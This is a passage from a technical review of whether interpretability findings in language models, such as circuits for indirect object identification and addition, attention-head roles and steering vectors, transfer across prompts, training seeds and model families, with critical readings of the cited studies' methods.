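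The teams also mostly used different prompts, but their results are fairly similar on the kind that both tested. Nainani and colleagues kept ordinary first names throughout, so they never tried the letter labels that caused problems in all three of Rai and colleagues' models. One of Rai and colleagues' versions does have the same form as DoubleIO, with an extra sentence that mentions Mary. On GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on ordinary prompts transferred to that version, scoring 0.61 against 0.56 for the circuit found on the version itself. The version's circuit did not transfer to ordinary prompts, where it scored 0.55 against 0.73 for the ordinary circuit. When Rai and colleagues ablated each connection directly instead of estimating its effect with gradients, the resulting circuits transferred in both directions and all scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

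Rai and colleagues also count failures differently. They count only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots passes. On Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the dedicated circuit scored 1.11, and they count this as a successful transfer. The IOI circuit's 2.586 on TripleIO would also pass under this rule, but Nainani and colleagues treat it as unfaithful. That seems right, because a circuit that doubles the model's logit difference describes the model about as badly as one that halves it. Penalising distance from 1 in either direction would turn some of the 172 successes into failures.

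### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In Llama, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks evidently need different connections. The researchers then searched for a single circuit on a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each dedicated circuit did on its own task.

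The mixed circuit appears to combine the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Since the mixed circuit had the same size limit of 5% of the model's connections, each dedicated circuit must contain many connections that its task doesn't need. The limit is generous, at roughly 50,000 connections in Llama.

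The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and tasks that the researchers tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with a cruder gradient method. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit worked for addition (0.71) but hardly at all for entity binding (0.08). So the search does not always produce a mixture, but a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms, and you can't tell from its score whether it does.

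This matters for single tasks because researchers rarely know in advance whether the model uses the same mechanism for all their prompts. Suppose it handles half the prompts in a dataset by one mechanism and half by another. A search on the whole dataset can return a combined circuit with a high score, and the circuit will score similarly on a fresh sample from the same dataset. A researcher who explains the circuit as one algorithm will be wrong about how the model handles either half.

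Rai and colleagues propose a procedure that records which connections matter on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and then finds one circuit per group. On mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from a single task. The procedure also largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, although the researchers had set the correct number of groups. The groups' circuits then showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining pairs, the procedure was not consistently better than random grouping. At present, it can suggest where a finding might stop generalising, but a transfer test is still needed to confirm this.

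### Reuse within a task and specificity between tasks

Comparing types of prompt doesn't show how much the circuit varies from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, IOI and three kinds of multiple-choice question.

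Each example's circuit consists of the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. Li and Subramani ran the analysis once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) as the units, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The task's circuit S(P) contains every unit that occurs in at least a share P of the examples' circuits. If C(i) is the circuit for example i, then

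Reuse@P = average over examples of |S(P) ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

The vertical bars denote the number of components. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them belong to the task's circuit, that example contributes 0.9. A high average means that most of the components that matter on one example also matter on many others.

Under EAP-IG with P at 50%, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Relevance patching, a different attribution method, gave 78.4% and 4.5%. So the same heads and blocks matter on most examples of a task, but the important neurons inside the blocks mostly change from example to example.

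Reuse alone doesn't make a circuit informative about its task, because a component that every task needs would also recur. Li and Subramani therefore set the task circuit's units to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on 200 other examples. For task A, with T tasks in all,

specificity gap(A) = drop(A, A's circuit) − [sum of drop(A, B's circuit) over all other tasks B] / (T − 1)

Here drop(A, B's circuit) is how many percentage points accuracy on task A falls when the researchers ablate B's circuit. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when they ablate the addition circuit, and by an average of 55 points when they ablate one of the other five circuits, the gap is 5 points.

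| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse at P = 50% | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Ablating a task's own component circuit therefore did about as much damage as ablating another task's. The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13 and 14 points. In the other three models, the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Replacing units with their average values instead of zeros gave similar results, with component gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

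Circuits reuse many of the same components partly because there are so few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and for addition an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks under EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from the same 26 must have at least 22 in common, so circuits will look similar across both examples and tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because heads made up more than half of most component circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, and their EAP-IG gaps were still below 3 points. Another possible cause is that ablating many MLP blocks at once ruins the model for every task, in which case the accuracy drops can't distinguish one circuit from another.

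Components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits were not very specific either. Ablating them usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neurons show the opposite pattern, with high specificity and little reuse. Sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were nearly equal.

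In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features occurred in the circuits for at least half of the IOI examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Despite this low reuse, the model could still follow the same procedure on every prompt, using a feature for "Mary" when the answer is "Mary" and one for "Frodo" when it is "Frodo".

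The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. Circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who changes both the inputs and the attribution method between experiments therefore cannot tell whether the inputs caused a difference in the circuits.

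### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Li and Subramani found that their component circuits were barely specific to their tasks, but Rai and colleagues found that the addition circuit was useless for entity binding. These results are compatible because the methods differ. Li and Subramani remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running to test whether a task needs it, whereas Rai and colleagues ablate everything else to test whether the circuit is enough on its own. Rai and colleagues also select connections, while Li and Subramani select whole components or neurons.

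Both can be right. Suppose tasks A and B need the same MLP block, M, but task A needs the connection to M from head 1 and task B needs the connection from head 2.

- Removing A's components (head 1 and M) breaks both tasks, because both lose M. By Li and Subramani's measure, A's circuit is not specific.
- Keeping only A's connections preserves A but not B, because head 2's signal no longer reaches M. By Rai and colleagues' measure, A's circuit does not transfer to B.
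- Keeping both sets of connections preserves both tasks, as the mixed circuits did.

The 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this explanation. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads sends most of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern with no obvious link to any particular task. Running both tests on one set of circuits would show whether the explanation is correct, since the studies also differ in their models and in several tasks.

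The tests are not interchangeable in practice. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour without side effects needs to know what else breaks when the circuit is removed, and they can't infer this from high faithfulness. Explaining the behaviour on new prompts requires a circuit that reproduces it on those prompts.

### Does the model generalise, or the explanation?

Results so far include cases where the circuit transfers to new inputs and cases where it doesn't, both for models that perform well on those inputs and for models that perform poorly.

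| | The circuit transfers | The circuit does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model does about as well on the new inputs** | Llama on addition: at least 97% accuracy with symbols and with a worded question, and shortfalls of at most 0.03 | Llama on IOI: 100% accuracy with names and with letters, but shortfalls of 0.10 and 0.14 |
| **The model does worse on the new inputs** | GPT-2 Small on sequence completion: accuracy falls from 100% to 65%, but the easy version's circuit scores 0.89 on the hardest version, whose own circuit scores 0.82 | GPT-2 Small on TripleIO: the logit difference falls from 3.48 to 1.23, while the circuit's stays above 3 |

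A model's good performance on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation still applies. Llama scored perfectly on both versions of IOI even though the circuits differed. A fall in accuracy doesn't refute an explanation either, because a correct account of a mechanism should also cover the cases where the mechanism fails.

The two may still be related. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal values can predict which new inputs it will get right. They gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 =") and words in English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits.

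For each problem, the researchers also ran a version with the plus and minus signs swapped. They scored individual MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt by how much each contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the altered one. Because they used the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, the method works even where the model is usually wrong. The top 1% of neurons on problems written in digits made up the "numeric circuit". They found circuits for the other formats in the same way and measured how much the circuits overlapped.

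| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. The models more often solve the formats with more overlap, and models with more overlap tend to be more accurate. But 13 models are a small sample, and several belong to the same family. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 would run from about 0.34 to 0.92.

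Cause and effect are also unclear at this level. If a model has no reliable way to solve problems in Italian, its attribution scores there may be mostly noise, which would produce a low overlap. The low overlap would then be a result of the model's failure in Italian rather than the cause of it.

Predictions for individual problems avoid some of these difficulties because they compare problems within the same format and model. De Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's neurons on each problem and found that models more often solved problems with a higher sum. The median correlation was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, and the correlation was significant in 32 of the 39 combinations of model and format. The method predicts failure better than success, because the answer was almost always wrong when the circuit hardly contributed, while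 a strong contribution made a correct answer more likely but far from certain.

The researchers then checked the approximation with real patching. They ran the altered problem with the numeric circuit's neurons set to their values from the original problem, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned. More of it returned on problems the model solved, and this relationship was much stronger for the numeric circuit than for random neurons.

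They also compared the circuit with other predictors, on Llama-3.1-8B. In English, the circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). Uncertainty explained more than the circuit in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit did at least as well as probes trained on 2,000 problems written in digits. Someone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer could start with the model's uncertainty, which is easier to compute, though the circuit adds some information in all three languages.

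A further experiment suggests that the circuit must come from problems the model can solve. A numeric circuit from 1,600 correctly solved problems predicted success in the other formats, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. The correlations were only −0.05 to 0.11 for a circuit from 400 incorrectly solved problems, though the smaller sample may account for some of the difference.

This study supports a link between the two kinds of generalisation but does not replace a transfer test. De Varda and colleagues did not measure whether the numeric circuit alone reproduces the model's answers to problems written in words. They also say that using the same neurons need not mean using the same algorithm, and that they have no theory of when the link should hold.

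De Varda and colleagues' results look quite different from those of Rai and colleagues, whose addition circuits transferred almost perfectly between symbols and worded questions in a Llama model of the same size. However, Rai and colleagues kept the digits in their worded questions, as in "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", whereas de Varda and colleagues spelled the numbers out. The model may therefore have difficulty converting number words, rather than handling the sentence around them. De Varda and colleagues' problems, with up to three numbers of three digits, are also harder, which could explain some of the difference. Repeating Rai and colleagues' transfer test with the numbers spelled out would test whether number words reduce transfer when the problems are otherwise the same.

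## Changing the model: seeds, sizes and families

Researchers can test a circuit on new prompts without changing it, but head numbers do not correspond between models, even when one is a retrained copy of the same architecture. To test whether a finding holds in another model, researchers first have to decide what would count as the same mechanism.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers compare cell types across animals by gene expression, connections and activity over time, even though no two brains are identical. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond. The examples here apply these axes to previous-token heads.

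| Axis | What the mechanisms have in common | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Every model has heads that do the job of a previous-token head |
| Positional | Where they are, by layer number or relative depth | These heads are halfway through the layers in every model |
| Developmental | When they form during training | They form after about 2 billion tokens in every model |
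| Relational | How they relate to other components | Induction heads appear in the layer right after them in every model |
| Configurational | Their geometry, in the weights or the internal values | Their weights occupy the same region of weight space in every model |

Two mechanisms can match on some axes and not on others. Trott considers function the minimum, since two heads that do different things are not the same mechanism even if they form at the same time in the same layer. Trott answers the objection that only function then matters by arguing that agreement on other axes makes it more credible that two circuits are the same, and that disagreements can be informative, especially if they vary with a property such as model size. This is reasonable, but researchers still have to decide how narrowly to define the function, since "attends to names" would fit many more heads than "copies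 the name that occurs only once".

Induction heads have the best record of generalising so far. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on a previous-token head, so the relational axis is part of its definition. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues (2022) and later work as evidence that induction heads occur in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths, and form at similar points in training. Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the configurational axis.

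### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions trained from different random seeds, for a total of 36 networks. Trott examined each network at 16 checkpoints (copies saved during training) on ten English stories of about 1,000 words.

For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the measure is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

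R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention the head gives to token j when processing token i. If a sentence has four tokens and these shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, R is 0.8. At each checkpoint, Trott took the highest R of any head in the network.

This maximum rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single smooth function of the logarithm of the training step fitted all 36 networks with an R² of 0.95. The correlation between two networks' trajectories averaged 0.99 when the networks were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

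The correlations probably overstate the agreement, because any two curves that stay low, rise once and level off at about the same time will correlate strongly. In Trott's fitted curve, the onset falls between 512 and 2,000 steps. This fourfold range is still quite consistent for networks that differ up to thirtyfold in size.

The heads' position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Agreement between model sizes was low, though the heads showed some tendency to form in the middle layers. When Trott instead measured the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the current one, the positional results changed, while the developmental results stayed much the same.

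The main limitation is that R measures where a head attends, not how it affects the output. Trott describes the assessment as purely behavioural. A head could attend to the previous token and add nothing that later layers use. The study is therefore good evidence about timing in Pythia, but it does not test function, the one axis Trott considers necessary.

Trott also answers objections to the project:

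- **The test was too easy.** Previous-token heads are very simple, and all the models came from one family with the same training data. Trott replies that if findings can generalise at all, they should do so here. That makes it a sensible first test, but success says little about a circuit as complicated as the one for IOI.
- **Most developers do not release several seeds or checkpoints.** Trott accepts this but says that it makes the question harder to study, not less important. Researchers can use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study of position doesn't need checkpoints.

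Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike even if discovery were automated. The objection that automation makes generalising unnecessary becomes stronger as the tools improve, but Trott's reply still applies because the tools can give different circuits even for one model. Someone comparing two models therefore needs a criterion for which differences count.

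### The universality hypothesis

In their work on image models, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Their hope for a catalogue of circuits depends on it, but they allowed that it might hold only partly, so that some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others afresh for each model.

In language models, much of the early evidence concerned what circuits do and when they form. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits through the training of Pythia models and found fairly similar trajectories across model sizes. Trott reviewed this and related work and estimated that several specialised circuits start to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion training tokens.

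Small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks let researchers compare whole algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face and composing rotations or permutations. They found mixed evidence for universality, since the networks used one family of solutions but learned different members of it.

Modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock (8 + 9 = 5), led to a sharper disagreement. Zhong and colleagues (2023) described two algorithms that networks learn for it, the "clock" and the "pizza". Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, n is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the frequency.

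The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, so doubling it gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°. Their midpoint is at 90°, and doubling that gives 180°, which is 6. However, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as a and b move apart on the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

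The algorithms therefore make different predictions. At a single frequency, the strength of the answer depends on the difference a − b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that earlier researchers mistook variation between neurons for different algorithms. In their account, transformers and simpler networks all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. To add 8 and 9 modulo 15, one can add their remainders separately:

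- 8 has remainders (2, 3) and 9 has remainders (0, 4).
- The sums are (2, 7), or (2, 2) after wrapping 7 around at 5.
- The only number from 0 to 14 with remainders (2, 2) is 2, which is 17 modulo 15.

A coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder, such as 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 when divided by 3. McCracken and colleagues report that neurons are active only on approximate cosets. Their theory also predicts that networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer need a number of features that grows only with the logarithm of n, and their experiments confirm this.

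Describing the networks with one abstract algorithm need not contradict describing them with two concrete ones. The abstract account describes the general strategy the networks share, and it covers more networks. But predicting which pairs of numbers produce a weak signal requires knowing whether the network takes midpoints. A more abstract finding generalises more easily partly because it makes fewer predictions about each network.

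### Retraining the same architecture

The smallest change to the model is to retrain the same architecture from another seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each of the smaller configurations 50 times and each of those the size of GPT-2 Small five times, for about 1,200 networks in total.

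To compare networks, they took each head in one network and found the head in the same layer of another network with the most similar attention pattern. If sim(h, j) is the cosine similarity of two heads' attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts, then

stability(h) = average over the other networks of [the highest sim(h, j) for any head j in the same layer]

A score of 1 means that every other network has a head with the same pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In all 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was around the middle, at 40% to 80% of the depth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and longer prompts lowered them.

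The networks' heads were also more stable when Bali and colleagues trained them with AdamW, a common training procedure that shrinks the weights in a separate step, instead of the older Adam. The improvement was clear in the deeper models, while predictive performance hardly changed. So whether a finding about heads generalises may depend on a training choice that barely affects how well the model performs.

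Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads matter more to performance in later layers, but the correlations are small and noisy. They compared attention patterns, as Trott did, but heads with similar patterns can write different information.

They found the residual stream more stable than the heads, which suggests that different heads can jointly produce similar internal values. The comparison is indirect, because they scored the residual stream with a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. If one network's values are a rotated copy of the other's, CKA gives a perfect score even though no individual direction means the same thing in both.

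*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports almost exactly this situation in nine seeds of Pythia-70M. The networks' residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructs the internal values of another less accurately than a constant guess of their average would. But the features do transfer after an alignment step that finds the rotation R with the smallest total error,

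Σ ‖R x(i) − y(i)‖²

where x(i) and y(i) are the two networks' internal values on the same input. One batch of inputs is enough to fit R. The claim that a feature is a particular direction v therefore fails in a new seed, while the claim that it is the direction Rv succeeds. Fitting R requires the second network's internal values, so this does not help with a model whose internals are inaccessible.

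In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a causal comparison of how many attention heads it takes to carry the answer in IOI. Their interchange interventions replaced the last-token outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt whose answer was the other name. An intervention succeeded if the model then preferred that name. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose success rate exceeds a threshold. This definition is much narrower than the one behind the 26-head circuit, which also includes the heads that detect the repeated name.

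He and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture that differ among themselves only in their seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 Small needed three of its 144 heads, while each of the others needed only two and had exactly one pair that was sufficient. The five others share a training recipe, so the difference from GPT-2 Small may come from the recipe instead of the seed. At a threshold of 95%, however, the five also differed among themselves, with some needing two heads and others three.

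A count like this can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another. At a 90% threshold, the first network has a circuit size of two and the second at least three, although the pairs are almost equally effective. He and colleagues found that one model's circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. So the result refutes the claim that equally accurate models have circuits of the same size, but doesn't show that the models use different algorithms.

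### Four tasks in three model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which differ in more than their seed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks and so uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. The four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, where the model reads where two people live and recalls one of the cities.

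For each type of head, Xu selected the heads with the expected attention pattern, mean-ablated them and measured the change in accuracy. For most of the task-specific types, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers as a control. On IOI, the changes in percentage points were:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
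| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models give the right name a higher score than the wrong one on over 99% of prompts, but a different type of head has the largest effect in each. Ablating the previous-token heads in Pythia did not reduce its accuracy on Greater-Than, so the ablation does not simply break the model. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits works across models, but that the circuits it finds in one model do not generalise to others.

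Whether these data count for or against generalisation depends on how one states the finding.

| Claim about IOI | Do Xu's data support it? |
|---|---|
| The same type of head has the largest effect in every model | No. It is previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE |
| Name movers help every model choose the right name | No. Ablating them slightly improves Pythia's accuracy |
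| Every model has heads that attend to the right name from the last position | Yes |
| S-inhibition heads help every model favour the right name | Mostly. Ablating them lowers accuracy in Pythia and OLMo, and lowers the logit difference in OLMoE from 3.95 to 0.95 |

The function of S-inhibition heads seems to recur across Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, though its importance varies and the circuit around it changes. Xu's emphasis on the largest effect obscures this. The heads have almost the same effect on accuracy in Pythia as in OLMo, and Xu ranks them second in Pythia only because the previous-token heads have an even larger effect. In OLMoE, they appear irrelevant if one measures only accuracy.

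The name movers show the opposite problem, because every model has heads with the right attention pattern, but in Pythia they are not needed for the answer when the rest of the model is intact. Redundancy may explain this. Ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 when only the S-inhibition heads were ablated, and made the model favour the wrong name on average. A study of attention patterns alone, like Trott's, would count all three models as having the same mechanism.

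*What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares code models, similarly argues for splitting universality into separate questions. For example, the amount of circuit sharing between languages differed across models, but the ranking was the same.

Some of Xu's broader conclusions are weaker than the IOI results. Xu says that no two of the 12 task-model combinations have the same leading type of head with a comparable effect. But in variable binding, previous-token heads lead in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38), and those effects look comparable.

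Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads, because these heads have the largest effect in OLMoE on three of four tasks. One of the three, Greater-Than, is close to a tie. Ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task's own heads, but ablating the task's own heads lowered the logit difference slightly more (2.33 against 2.21). Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis for others to test, which is appropriate because it rests on a single mixture-of-experts model.

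More basically, Xu had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences may come from the architecture, the training data or just the seed. Xu acknowledges that only retraining the models would settle which. When Xu trained a smaller model from six seeds, which heads were induction heads varied from seed to seed. It is unknown whether the most important type of head also changes.

Xu's baseline for GPT-2 Small also looks wrong. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name only 57% of the time and concludes that it cannot do IOI. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, He and colleagues at least 98.9%, and even the lower figure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is 79.7%. Xu's prompts or scoring probably disadvantage GPT-2 Small. The three larger models scored well on the same prompts, so this need not affect the comparison between them, but it undermines the claim that IOI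 requires a model with around a billion parameters.

### Separating differences between models from noise

To compare circuits between models, researchers also need to measure how much the circuit varies across repeated searches on one model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers ran an automated search on five Pythia models, three times under each of five input conditions. Of the connections specific to one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of the three runs. Connections common to all five conditions were much more stable, with 57% to 82% appearing in every run.

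Suppose two searches on model A share 60% of their connections, while a search on A and a search on model B share 50%. The 50% is hard to interpret alone, because most of the apparent difference between the models would also appear between two searches on A.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52% to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Unless we know how similar the circuits from repeated searches on one model are, it is unclear how much of the remaining 18% to 48% comes from differences between the models. The paper cautions that claims of universality would need much broader evidence.

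Relationships between tasks may generalise across models better than findings about individual components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) groups tasks by how similar their internal gradient patterns are. The groups were the same in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small except for one task. For example, two number-comparison tasks formed one group and subject-verb agreement tasks another. But the components that all the tasks share were in the early layers of GPT-2 Small and the middle to late layers of Pythia. In Sun and Toneva's test, the two families' IOI mechanisms had little similarity, so models may organise tasks in similar ways but carry out a particular task differently.

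### Larger models

Xu's models are small by current standards. Xu suggests that if the differences persist at 70 billion parameters and above, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4, but Xu tested none of those models.

Evidence from somewhat larger models is more favourable to generalisation, at least for function. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 models that learns patterns from the input text. Its context heads identify which hidden context generated the current part of a sequence, and its induction heads use that information to predict what comes next. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on four other models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families. All four had both types of head. Ablations, with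 random heads as a control, again showed that the induction heads depended on the context heads.

This is good evidence on the functional and relational axes. The researchers identified the heads separately in each model by testing what information they carry, so this is not evidence that specific components transfer between models.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for a shared mechanism in subspaces instead of attention heads. In each of six models (GPT-2 in three sizes, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5), researchers separately fitted a subspace of the internal values that controls the answer to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Intervening on it reversed the choice between the two names in every model. The result supports the claim that each model has a compact internal variable for the answer, but not that the models compute this variable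 in the same way.

He and colleagues tested seven models from three families, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They found that the number of heads needed to recall a country's capital did not increase steadily with model size. In one family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

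Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model of roughly the scale Xu has in mind, answers multiple-choice questions. Xu cites their work as evidence that the same task uses different specific heads. This agrees with Xu's prediction, but even two seeds of a small model would be expected to use different heads.

Two studies found trends with model size, but neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what happens at 70 billion parameters, because the studies measured different things and only tested models with fewer than half a billion. In Trott's study, previous-token heads formed at more similar points in training among larger models than among smaller ones. In Bali and colleagues' study, deeper models had less stable heads in their middle layers.

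Xu's prediction is therefore plausible for specific heads and connections, which already vary between seeds of much smaller models. The evidence supports it much less for functions, several of which recur across model families at up to a few billion parameters. A researcher could reasonably use a circuit from one model as a list of functions to look for in a frontier model, but would have to locate the components and test their effects again.

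## Putting a finding to use: probes, features and steering on new data

Many people who use interpretability tools need only a probe that flags false statements, or a steering vector that reduces a model's flattery, rather than a full circuit. Using these tools also tests the findings behind them. If a direction in a model's activations represents truthfulness, a probe that reads it should work on kinds of statements absent from its training data.

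When a finding is put to use, two parts of Q(model, inputs, intervention, measure) change. The inputs are new, and the measure becomes success at a practical task. For steering, the measure is how much behaviour shifts. For probes, it is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so it has picked up something relevant, but not what its name implies.

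### Steering vectors across inputs and prompts

An early large test of steering came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from the average difference between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. They added it at strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the two answers. Steerability is the slope s of the best-fitting line:

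logit difference ≈ c + s × λ

If the logit difference rises from −1 at λ = −1 to 3 at λ = 1, the slope s is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

A steering vector can have a positive average slope but a negative slope on many questions. For example, a hypothetical vector with a slope of 3 on 60% of questions and −2 on the other 40% has an average slope of 1, so it seems to work. Tan and colleagues found several real datasets where nearly half of the questions had a negative slope.

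Some of this variation came from the answer format. The researchers had randomised which letter marked the trait, so the vector could not simply mean "A rather than B". Models were still easier to steer when a particular letter or word ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No") marked the trait, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

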